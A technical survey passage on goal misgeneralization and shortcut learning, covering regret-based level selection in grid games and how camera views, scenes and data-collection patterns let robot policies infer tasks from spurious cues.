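Brown and Young trained agents in two stages, changing the goal between them. One agent learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses. Afterwards it still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. On average across the two-stage agents, preferences for features of the first goal persisted whether or not the two goals shared a feature.

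When two goals shared a feature, training on the first limited what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses. It could already reach the new goal by heading for red objects, so the later training did little to teach it the shape. Reversing the order of the goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

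The order of the two stages mattered less overall than these cases suggest. Brown and Young scored versions of their model by how far its predictions were from the agents' actual choices. A perfect model would score 0, and one that predicted every outcome equally often would score 0.368. The full model scored 0.151. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, and one that ignored the first stage altogether scored 0.204.

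The mazes in the basic two-stage experiments contained only the new goal, so the agent lost no reward by keeping its old preference. A second round of training meant to repair an agent would probably work better if the old cue were present and led away from the reward.

### How many distinguishing levels training needs

The CoinRun result suggests that a few distinguishing levels may be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why there can be too few and measures what share is needed in three games.

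Suppose that a policy's return in each level, meaning its total reward with later rewards counting for less, lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. In all the other levels, pursuing the proxy goal perfectly is also the best way to pursue the intended one. A policy that always pursues the proxy therefore falls short of the best possible average return by

loss = α × (average loss in distinguishing levels) ≤ α

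If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, even if it earns nothing in those levels. Training is never perfect. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best return, and the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than ε, then this policy is an acceptable result.

The same policy can do very badly in deployment. If a share β of deployment levels are distinguishing levels, and the agent loses more than C in each distinguishing level by pursuing the proxy, then its average loss is more than βC. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, for example, the average loss is more than 0.45.

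The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible under these conditions, but not that it will happen. That depends on which policies the network learns most easily. To see what happens in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of the earlier games on a 13-by-13 grid:

- In "cheese in the corner", ordinary levels have the cheese in the top left corner, and distinguishing levels have it in a random place.
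- In "cheese on a dish", ordinary levels have the cheese and a dish on the same square, and distinguishing levels have them apart. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first gets no cheese. The input repeats the dish's position six times to make it a tempting cue.
- In "keys and chests", ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

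They first used domain randomization, which trains an agent on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution and which is also common in robot simulators. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels the agents needed, next to the earlier CoinRun result:

| Game | Share needed with domain randomization |
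| --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | 2% or less |

The CoinRun figure is an upper limit, because the researchers tested no smaller share above zero. The dish game may need fewer distinguishing levels than the corner game because the cheese also moves around in its ordinary levels, so the agent has to learn to find an object on the grid. In the corner game's ordinary levels, the agent can ignore every object and still succeed. Training for much longer slightly lowered the share of distinguishing levels needed in the dish game.

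Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the failures were due to the agents' goals. Agents that did badly in distinguishing levels still did well in ordinary ones. In the distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than there were chests to open.

### Choosing levels by regret

Needing 10% is inconvenient, because a builder may not know what the proxy is or which levels would reveal it. The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied changes the mix of levels during training, using a quantity called regret:

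regret of a policy in a level = best possible return in that level − the policy's return

An agent that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary, here a program that picks training levels, can therefore look for levels where the agent's regret is high and train the agent on them, without any information about corners. If the agent learns to find the cheese wherever it is, its regret on those levels falls and the adversary moves on to others.

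In its ideal form, this training minimizes the policy's highest regret over all the level mixes the adversary could choose. The researchers prove that this prevents goal misgeneralization. A policy that plays every level perfectly has zero regret, so the minimum is zero. A policy whose highest regret is within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels, no matter how rare they were in the original distribution. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, and the guarantee is weaker when part of it is hidden.

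An adversary that minimizes the agent's return will pick mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agent learns nothing from these mazes because every policy gets zero reward. Maximizing regret avoids them, since no policy could do better than the agent does. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing return, the agents failed even in ordinary levels.

They tested two practical adversaries, both of which keep a store of 4,096 levels:

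- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws new levels from the original distribution and estimates the agent's regret in each. It keeps the levels with the highest regret and trains the agent on them.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting place. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could make many variants of a distinguishing level that the program had already found.

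Both usually trained the agent on far more distinguishing levels than the original distribution contained. In the corner game, every version prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization failed at that share. ACCEL did best when it could calculate regret exactly, and was then robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

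An adversary that can only copy or replay distinguishing levels must first encounter at least one. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

The researchers took one maze from the corner game, moved the cheese to each of 122 positions and tested one agent from each training setup. Agents trained with the better methods succeeded in more positions, but some still failed when the cheese was in certain places. Training also took nearly twice as long, about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese games, because estimating regret requires playing extra levels.

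### When the regret estimate is wrong

To calculate regret exactly, a program has to know the best possible return in each level. In these games it can work this out from the shortest paths through the maze. For keys and chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting them. Most real tasks offer no such calculation, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate that works in any game:

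estimated regret = highest return so far in this level − current average return in this level

This worked fairly well in the two cheese games, where a wandering mouse sometimes finds the cheese by accident. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain domain randomization.

The agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in a level with only three chests. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9, but the agent always collects too many keys first and earns 0.3. Its highest return so far is also 0.3, so the estimated regret is zero when the true regret is 0.6. The adversary then discards the level that would have corrected the agent. ACCEL suffered more from this than PLR did, apparently because it can alter levels more freely, which let it follow the wrong estimates further.

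ACCEL succeeded in the same game when it was given exact regret, so the problem was the regret estimate rather than choosing levels by regret. But in a new task, a builder would have to rely on an estimate. The estimate is least reliable when the intended behaviour is hard to discover by accident, which is also when an agent is most likely to learn an easier proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate agent to estimate the best possible return, or using a critic's predictions.

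### Reaching the levels and rewarding them correctly

Even a perfect regret estimate helps only if distinguishing levels are available for training once the program has found them. A maze generator can supply them easily because it can put the cheese anywhere. They are harder to obtain if the distinguishing situation is a rare event in the physical world or one that the simulator cannot produce.

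The other assumption is that the reward is right in those levels. Suppose the designer of the corner game had rewarded the mouse for reaching the top left corner instead of the cheese. That reward would be correct in every ordinary level but wrong in almost every distinguishing one. An agent that ran to the corner would have no regret anywhere, so regret would not lead the adversary to pick the levels that reveal the mistake. Someone has to decide what the goal is in unusual cases, just as they would have to decide whether shape or colour is the core feature in a set of pictures.

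Armstrong and colleagues used ACE, a proprietary algorithm of the company Aligned AI. After the usual CoinRun training, their agent explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. ACE compared its recordings of these levels with the original training levels and formed two hypotheses about what earns the reward: getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end of the level. It could then show a person one picture for each hypothesis and ask which was correct.

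After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A version that pursued both goals, with no human choosing between them, got it in 65.4%. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward in such levels, so it is hard to judge how much the method could still improve. The method replaces the reward with a single human choice, but it still needs levels in which the coin is not at the right-hand end.

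## Collecting robot demonstrations so that camera and scene do not reveal the task

Collecting new data for a robot that learns by imitation takes more work than generating new maze levels, because a person usually has to arrange the objects, place the camera and guide the arm through the task. Laboratories therefore pool their recordings, but this can create a spurious cue. If each laboratory films its own tasks from its own camera position, the robot can identify the task from the camera view.

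Xing and colleagues studied this problem mainly in vision-language-action models. These are robot policies, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In one test, they told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the policies' pooled training data. All three picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another part.

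### Fragmentation in pooled robot data

Those policies had learned from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), which combines more than 60 robot datasets, according to Ji, Polavaram and colleagues in *OXE-AugE*. OXE contains over a million recorded episodes, but its parts are narrow and hardly overlap.

Xing and colleagues measured this in 27 of the sub-datasets. They used two pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, and did the same for the instructions with CLIP. Two items count as similar if their lists are close together. Diversity is the inverse of the average similarity between random pairs of items within a sub-dataset, and disparity is the inverse of the average similarity between items from different sub-datasets. Higher values of either measure mean the items are less alike.

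The sub-datasets were far less diverse than ordinary image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a robot dataset designed for variety, fell short of them by several orders of magnitude. Most sub-datasets had fewer than ten distinct tasks. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of pairs of sub-datasets shared any task.

The disparity result depends on how close two images must be to count as similar. OXE's parts are more alike than the image collections are under a loose standard, since most of OXE's parts show a robot arm at an indoor table, but less alike under a strict one, because two laboratories almost never produce nearly identical scenes.

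Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, people moved around in the background while the robot worked through its tasks, so the background changed along with the task. One from Carnegie Mellon consists of separate scenes, each with its own task. In a third, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally, but this is harmless because the tasks didn't change with it.

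In a fragmented dataset, a policy can identify the task from either the instruction or the view. Xing and colleagues suggest that it relies more on the view because the instructions in different sub-datasets are fairly similar, while the images are far apart. In a simple linear model, the first training step changes the weight on a feature in proportion to how strongly the feature varies with the right answer. Moving two groups of images further apart increases that variation, so the model starts to rely on the view sooner. The argument is about linear models, and the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis for large policies.

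### How much the view reveals about the task

Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large sub-datasets. Let u be the object's position, with the instruction that goes with it, and v the camera's viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent, but the sub-datasets share no positions or viewpoints, so u and v are dependent in the combined dataset.

Entropy, written H, measures variety. In bits, it is 0 for a single value, 1 for two equally likely values and 2 for four. To specify a position in the whole dataset takes one bit to say which sub-dataset it belongs to, plus the average entropy within the two:

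H(u) = 1 + ½ [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]

The same holds for v. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing more about the position, so the mutual information I(u, v) is exactly one bit. Normalized mutual information is twice this amount divided by H(u) + H(v). If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, the result is

2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the value is 1, so the view completely identifies the task. If each has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the value falls to 4/12, or 0.33.

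In the second case, however, a policy can still use the view to rule out half the tasks, though it must look at the object or read the instruction to choose among the remaining four. Variety within each part makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it.

Removing the correlation between position and viewpoint requires the sub-datasets to overlap, and the shared values need to be about equally common in both. Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size contain the same two positions and two viewpoints. Position and viewpoint vary independently within each, but position 1 and viewpoint 1 each appear in 90% of recordings in the first and 10% in the second. The normalized mutual information between position and viewpoint in the combined data is then 0.32. Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for overlapping sub-datasets, but their proof does not account for differences in frequency,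 so the bound would be 0 here.

### Controlled tests in simulation

To test whether diversity and disparity affect real policies, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They chose ten tasks in which the arm must put a bowl on a red plate, with the bowl starting in a different place in each task. In the demonstrations, 200 per task, they paired one set of starting positions with one range of camera angles and another set with another range. At test time they swapped the ranges.

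Three policies were trained: Diffusion Policy, which sees images but gets no instruction; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0, a larger one already trained on a lot of robot data. People watched the test videos and gave each a shortcut score. A run scored 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with the view, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully, and 0.5 if the behaviour was unclear or in between.

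Widening each range of angles or moving the two ranges closer together reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three policies. Results ranged from complete reliance, with no success when the views were swapped, to no reliance and some success. The shortcut disappeared before success began, so a policy that has stopped doing the wrong task may still be unable to do the right one. π0 relied on the shortcut despite its pretraining.

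More starting positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy. The researchers think Diffusion Policy had trouble identifying which features of the scene mattered because it received no instruction.

In one experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, which split two sub-datasets into ten smaller ones. MiniVLA's success on swapped combinations fell to zero. The formula for two sub-datasets helps to explain this. Normalized mutual information between viewpoint and task is about 0.46 when two viewpoints cover five tasks each, and 1 when each of the ten tasks has its own viewpoint.

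A different team got much the same result a year later. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, filmed five of the tasks only from the left and the other five only from the right, then swapped the sides. They also tried two remedies that leave the ten tasks' demonstrations as they are:

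| Training | Success, usual views | Success, swapped views | Did the view's task instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Ordinary, plus altered recordings from other datasets | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| New training objective | 66% | 58% | 5% |
| New objective without prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |

The altered recordings came from other robot datasets. They had new camera angles, backgrounds, lighting and image noise, but did not pair these ten tasks with the opposite views. They improved performance on the usual views but barely affected the shortcut.

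For the new objective, Kim and colleagues used the same altered recordings to train a network to represent a clip the same way before and after alteration. They then trained the policy to predict this representation of what would happen next and to keep information about the view out of its representation of the present. In a real-robot experiment where target colours were paired with viewpoints during training, the method raised the success rate on swapped pairings from 29.7% to 80.2%.

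This is an important addition because Xing and colleagues had considered only changes to the data. A fragmented set of demonstrations need not always produce a shortcut. But the method needs a separate network trained on about 158,000 recordings, and it covers only the kinds of change that someone has thought to simulate. Kim and colleagues note that it does not address cues such as the layout of the objects or the demonstrator's style.

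### Linking two cameras with a third object

Xing and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm filmed by two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the robot putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of it doing the same with a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction specified which to pick up. They then tested π0 on each instruction using the other camera.

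They tried two ways of connecting the halves. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The second used ZeroNVS, a model that generates a view of a scene from a new angle, to create the missing view of every training image.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Third object added, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
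| Generated views added | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object helped, although no new recording showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. It may have helped because it weakened the link between view and object. The normalized mutual information between the two is 1 before the addition. If the third object makes up half the recordings from each camera, the view and the object share only half a bit, and the normalized value falls to 0.4. The view does not predict whether the third object is present, so the policy has to learn at least one task that looks different from each side but requires the same behaviour.

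The experiments were small, with 10 trials for each swapped pairing. The 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 89% for 15 successes in 20 trials, and about 34% to 74% for 11 in 20. The improvement from 20% to 75% is therefore convincing, but the third object's lead over generated views could be chance. The experiments also didn't test a third object filmed from only one camera, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the link rather than from more demonstrations.

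Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Eye*, found a similar effect on a larger scale. They trained a policy to pick up five kinds of object, such as a watch and a roll of tape, using only recordings from one fixed camera. When tested with a moving camera, it succeeded 43% of the time. When half the training data instead showed the robot putting pens in a holder, filmed from many positions, success on the original five kinds of object rose to 83%. With a quarter as many episodes, success rose from 18% to 51%. Recording the pens took less effort than recording all five kinds of object from every angle would have.

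### Swapping objects in existing recordings

Editing existing recordings can also break a link between object and scene. Xing and colleagues filmed a banana only from the left, on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right, on a bare table. A program then cut out the object in each image, filled in the background and pasted the other object in the same place. It also put the original object back elsewhere in the scene, so the policy had to choose between the two.

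Training on the edited images lowered the shortcut score on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. It also lowered the score in SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates the scenes of two OXE sub-datasets, where the policy trained without edited images scored 1.0, the worst possible.

A lower shortcut score means that the robot went for the right object more often, whether or not it picked the object up. Xing and colleagues used a simplified form of editing and focused on the shortcut instead of success. The robot may go for the right object and still fail to pick it up, because the edit changes the picture but keeps the recorded movement, and a grip that suits a banana may not suit a watermelon. The scores are also human judgements, and the researchers do not report how often two people gave the same video the same score.

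They had not tried such editing on the whole of OXE, where it could require heavy computation and introduce serious artifacts. Ji and colleagues have since augmented OXE on a large scale, but their goal was to help policies transfer from one robot arm and gripper to another.

### When the camera moves but the holder does not

Varying the viewpoint can leave other cues in place. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used many camera positions to record pens going into a holder, but kept the holder still within each group of recordings. The policy succeeded 95.0% of the time with the holder in its usual place and 71.9% when they moved it by its own width. A policy trained on data that varied the holder's position and also included moving cameras succeeded 91.9% and 90.6% of the time. The comparison doesn't show how much each change helped, but moving the holder is the obvious remedy.

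Training on a mixture of still-camera and moving-camera recordings worked better than training on either alone. On tests with a moving camera, a policy trained on three still-camera recordings for every moving-camera one succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one trained only on still cameras in many positions and 54.8% for one trained only on moving-camera recordings. Tang and colleagues think constantly changing images make the task itself hard to learn. The best proportions differed between policies, so three to one is only a starting point.

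Recording from a few camera positions may not be enough either. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained from three positions succeeded in 80 of 90 trials from those positions. From three new positions, it succeeded in only 5 of 30 trials on the hardest task, which involved a headphone stand. Adding a training objective that compares the policy's actions across views raised this to 14 of 30 without new recordings.

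### Choosing which combinations to record

Recording every task from every view, on every table and in every light quickly becomes impossible, because N factors with k values each give k^N combinations. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns that include every value of every factor but only a few of the combinations. The table below shows the main patterns for two factors with four values each. The last column is normalized mutual information, calculated for equal numbers of demonstrations per combination.

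| Pattern | How the collector proceeds | Combinations | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal | Changes both factors each time and never reuses a value | 4 | 1 |
| Stair | Changes one factor, then the other, in turn | 7 | 0.56 |
| L | Varies one factor while the other keeps its starting value | 7 | 0.31 |
| Complete | Records everything | 16 | 0 |

In simulation, Gao and colleagues tested pairs of factors such as table texture, camera position and object position, with ten values each. The Diagonal, Stair and L patterns generally did better than random combinations for the same number of changes to the scene. With 20 changes, they did nearly as well as the Complete pattern, which needs 100. When all five factors varied at once, only Stair clearly beat random combinations.

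These results don't fully agree with the theory of fragmentation. In a Diagonal dataset, each value of one factor always appears with the same value of the other, just as each task had its own viewpoint in the experiment where MiniVLA failed. Yet Diagonal did nearly as well as Stair and L on pairs of factors, and Stair did better than L even though its factors were more dependent on each other. The two studies used different policies and tasks, so it isn't clear why their results differ. High mutual information therefore signals a risk of failure but doesn't reliably predict it. The variety of combinations also seems to matter.

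Gao and colleagues then had a real robot put a fork in a container, with four options each for the fork, the fork's position, the container, the table height and the table surface. They recorded ten demonstrations for each of 16 of the 1,024 possible combinations. A policy trained on demonstrations collected in the L pattern and an older robot dataset succeeded in 59 of 90 trials on new pairs of values. Without the older dataset, it succeeded in 28. A policy trained on the older dataset and 160 demonstrations of a single arrangement succeeded in 22.

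The advantage was larger in two kitchens new to the robot. The policy trained on Stair data succeeded in 31 of 40 trials and the one trained on L data in 24, while the policy trained on a single arrangement succeeded once. Without the older dataset, the Stair policy failed every time. A few well-chosen recordings worked because the policy could combine them with the much broader range of data in that dataset.

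The policy handled new combinations of some factors much better than others. It succeeded in 8 of 9 trials with new pairs of fork and table surface, but in only 2 of 9 with new pairs of fork position and table height. Fork position and table height both change how the arm must move, so a collector should record more combinations of factors like these. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) similarly recommends that data for instructions with several steps cover the dependencies that affect the action rather than every possible combination.

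Another way to choose is to find out which parts of an instruction a policy tends to ignore. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained policies on data in which, for example, every colour went with one kind of object. They then asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. A robot that reached for the star was following the colour, and one that reached for the red cup was following the kind of object. If N₁ runs followed one factor and N₂ the other, the first factor's dominance is

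(N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

Across six policies, colour usually had the most influence, followed by the kind of object, its location, the verb and its size. An AI model judged the videos, and its judgments matched people's on 88.7% of a sample of 80.

Qi and colleagues used this ranking to design a pattern they call V. It resembles Stair but adds combinations that hold a neglected factor constant while a dominant one varies, such as one movement performed on cups of every colour. They compared it with L and random choice on a real robot, with 16 instructions per task and 48 trials for each result:

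| Task and demonstrations | L | Random | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buns by colour and place, 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Buns by colour and place, 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Pizza seasoning by place and kind, 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Cups by movement and colour, 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

V scored highest every time, and with 100 bun demonstrations it also beat recording all 16 combinations, which left only about six demonstrations for each. In simulation, V did not always score highest. For verbs and sizes, one policy reached 51% with V and 68% with random choice, perhaps because size is hard to learn from any selection. L did worst in all four rows, though it had usually beaten random choice in the simulations of Gao and colleagues. Those simulations varied the surroundings, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the instruction, so a pattern that works for table textures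 may not work for verbs.

Some researchers keep the Diagonal pattern as a hard test for training methods. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), the demonstrations show a robot placing each of four cubes only on the plate of the same colour, which leaves 12 cube-plate pairings unrecorded. The paper's training method, CRAFT, did better than its baseline on those pairings.

### A procedure for collecting demonstrations

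Someone planning a new collection could proceed like this:

1. Choose which factors to vary. Xing and colleagues advise keeping a factor fixed if it is hard to vary and the robot doesn't need to cope with changes in it. For the others, *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) offers a way to divide the effort. It estimates how a policy's success grows with more data on each factor, so the collector can record more of whatever helps most.
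2. Vary the task and the scene independently. Several cameras recording every demonstration at once will give each task the same set of views without extra work for the robot. Shuffling the tasks within a session keeps daylight and background activity from changing along with them. (Simulators can do much of this automatically.)
3. Keep a log of the task, camera, background and object positions, and calculate the normalized mutual information between the task and each of the others before training. Continuous quantities such as camera angle have to be divided into ranges first.
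4. Add linking data wherever a value is close to 1. Two laboratories that cannot repeat each other's tasks can agree on one task that both record, in similar proportions.
5. Check that factors recombine before leaving out combinations. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) found that a policy could handle new combinations of a shadow's horizontal and vertical direction, but not necessarily of a lamp's position and the direction it pointed.

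If demonstrations have already been collected, finding the harmful ones may be enough. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with horizontal pulling. The robot succeeded only 44% of the time against that background, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white, and rebalancing the dataset raised success to 84%. Another method, which compared successful and failed runs, identified the stacked book as the cause instead.

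Further training on a robot's own attempts is a less reliable fix. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), a robot trained on standard demonstrations had to pack the grocery item named in its instruction. After this further training, it still knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 of 20 trials, and in 6 of those it then packed chewing gum instead. A policy first trained on the kind of data the paper proposes packed the wrong item in 3 of 20 trials before the further training and in none afterwards.

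## Training robots on randomized simulation and generated scenes

Real demonstrations usually show each task in only a few surroundings. In a simulator, a program can choose a new table texture, lighting, camera position and set of stray objects for every demonstration, independently of the task. Roboticists usually apply domain randomization this way.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) sets out when this should work. Suppose the simulator makes each image o(u, v) from task-relevant factors u and irrelevant factors v, drawn independently. Training then minimizes the average loss

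E_v E_u [ ℓ( f(o(u, v)), y ) ]

where f is the network, y is the right answer and ℓ measures the error. If y doesn't depend on v, this encourages the network to ignore v. A random table texture meets that condition. A cup's colour doesn't if the instruction asks for the red cup.

### From random textures to generated houses

In an early success, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, hoping that a real scene would look to the detector like another variation. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, and a robot used it to pick objects out of clutter.

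Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to whole buildings in *ProcTHOR*. Their program generates houses with different layouts and furniture, much as Procgen generates game levels. Agents trained on 10,000 of these houses, using only colour images, achieved the best results at the time on six benchmarks for navigation, rearranging objects and moving them with a robot arm.

Generated houses also provide training data for robot arms. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in about 94,000 environments. A policy trained on part of this data and no real robot data succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials. The comparison policy, π0.5, was trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data and succeeded in 39.2%. The two policies differ in design as well as data, so the comparison doesn't show how much randomization contributed.

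A smaller experiment in *MolmoB0T* varied the number of environments while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000. More environments made little difference to how well the robot picked up objects. The pretrained vision network may already have been robust to new backgrounds, which would have left little reliance on backgrounds for the extra environments to remove.

### How RoboTwin 2.0 makes demonstrations

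Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTwin 2.0*, built a simulator that generates demonstrations of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. (It also serves as a benchmark.) It randomizes five factors:

- **Clutter:** stray objects come from a library of 731, leaving out any that resemble the objects in the task.
- **Background:** tables and walls get one of 11,000 textures, which Stable Diffusion generated and people checked.
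- **Lighting:** the colour, type, brightness and position of the lights vary.
- **Table height:** this changes both the view and the movement the robot has to make.
- **Instruction:** the same task appears in many different wordings.

Leaving similar objects out of the clutter keeps the right action clear, but it gives the policy little practice in telling them apart.

A language model writes a program to move the simulated arms through each task, without a person guiding them. The simulator runs the program ten times, and a vision-language model looks for the step that failed. The language model then revises the program, up to five times. On ten test tasks, programs written with this feedback succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 62.1% for programs written in one attempt.

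### Randomized data against clean data

To measure the value of randomization, Chen and colleagues gave two pretrained policies, RDT and π0, further training on 9,600 simulated demonstrations from 32 tasks. The scenes were either all clean or all randomized. Each policy then learned the test tasks from 50 clean demonstrations per task, and the researchers tested it in randomized scenes. The table shows average success over eight tasks:

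| Further training | RDT | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| Clean scenes | 14.6% | 24.9% |
| Randomized scenes | 24.8% | 29.1% |

With the amount of data held constant, randomization added about 10 points for RDT and 4 for π0. Half of RDT's gain came from one task, stacking two bowls, and π0 did worse with randomized data on two of the eight tasks.

The researchers also tested RDT on a real robot, averaging over four tasks:

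| Test scene | 10 real demonstrations | The same plus 1,000 randomized simulated ones | Simulated ones only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear table, familiar background | 29.5% | 43.0% | not tested |
| Cluttered table, familiar background | 14.0% | 41.5% | not tested |
| Clear table, new background | 15.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| Cluttered table, new background | 9.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

This experiment had no group with 1,000 clean simulated demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Randomization probably helped too, because the gain was largest where the scene differed most from the real demonstrations. From the easiest scene to the hardest, success fell by 20.5 points without simulated data but by only 1 point with it.

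### Varying one factor at a time

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, used the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator to test the factors separately. They trained a vision-language-action model on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and tested it on a real robot, with no real training data for these tasks. Averaged over five tasks, the results were:

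| Factor randomized in training | Success on the real robot |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.2% |
| Stray objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Every row used the same number of demonstrations, so extra data can't explain the differences. Table height had the largest effect, but a higher table also requires a different movement, so cues don't account for all of that effect. The camera result is better evidence about cues, since moving the camera changes the image but not the correct movement.

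When the simulator changed the background in every frame instead of once per demonstration, the success rate rose further, from 15.4% to 21.0%. Changing the camera in every frame raised it from 20.8% to 26.7%. With only 100 demonstrations, a policy may learn to associate each fixed background with the movement recorded against it, but changing the background in every frame prevents this.

Training in simulation can produce gains of this size without randomization. Jin and colleagues also trained a version of the model by trial and error in clean simulated scenes, which raised its real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4%. Adding randomization raised it to 42.8%.

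The most useful factor to randomize differs between tasks, so a builder can't apply a ranking of factors from one robot to another. *VLK* (2026) tested a walking humanoid robot in simulation, varying both lighting and camera. It reports 41% success without visual randomization in training, 48% with random cameras, 87% with random lighting and 90% with both. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) also found that lighting mattered. Its door-opening robot had a success rate of 81% to 86% with random textures and lighting, 15 to 30 points lower without random lighting, and only 5% to 20% with neither.

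### Editing real recordings

Image and video generators can also vary the appearance of real demonstrations, as Xing and colleagues do by swapping objects and adding new camera views. The robot's recorded actions stay the same, so an edit is valid only if those actions are still correct for the new image. If an edit moves a cup by 5 cm, the recorded grasp will miss it. If an edit turns a red cup blue, an instruction to pick up the red cup must also change.

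*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tries to meet this condition by keeping the outlines in each frame. A vision-language model describes a recording and changes one detail in the description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator then redraws both camera views from the outlines and the new description, and the vision-language model rewrites the instruction to match.

The researchers compared three training sets, using the same number of training steps for each. LIBERO-Plus is a version of the LIBERO simulator tasks with altered scenes:

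| Training data | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original recordings | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| Half original, half redrawn | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Redrawn only | 77.0% | 64.3% |

The mixture improved success in altered scenes by 3.2 points. The largest gain, 22.5 points, was for new camera positions, although no edit had moved the camera. The generator redraws everything from outlines, so changing one detail in the description changes the whole picture. This makes it hard to tell which change helped.

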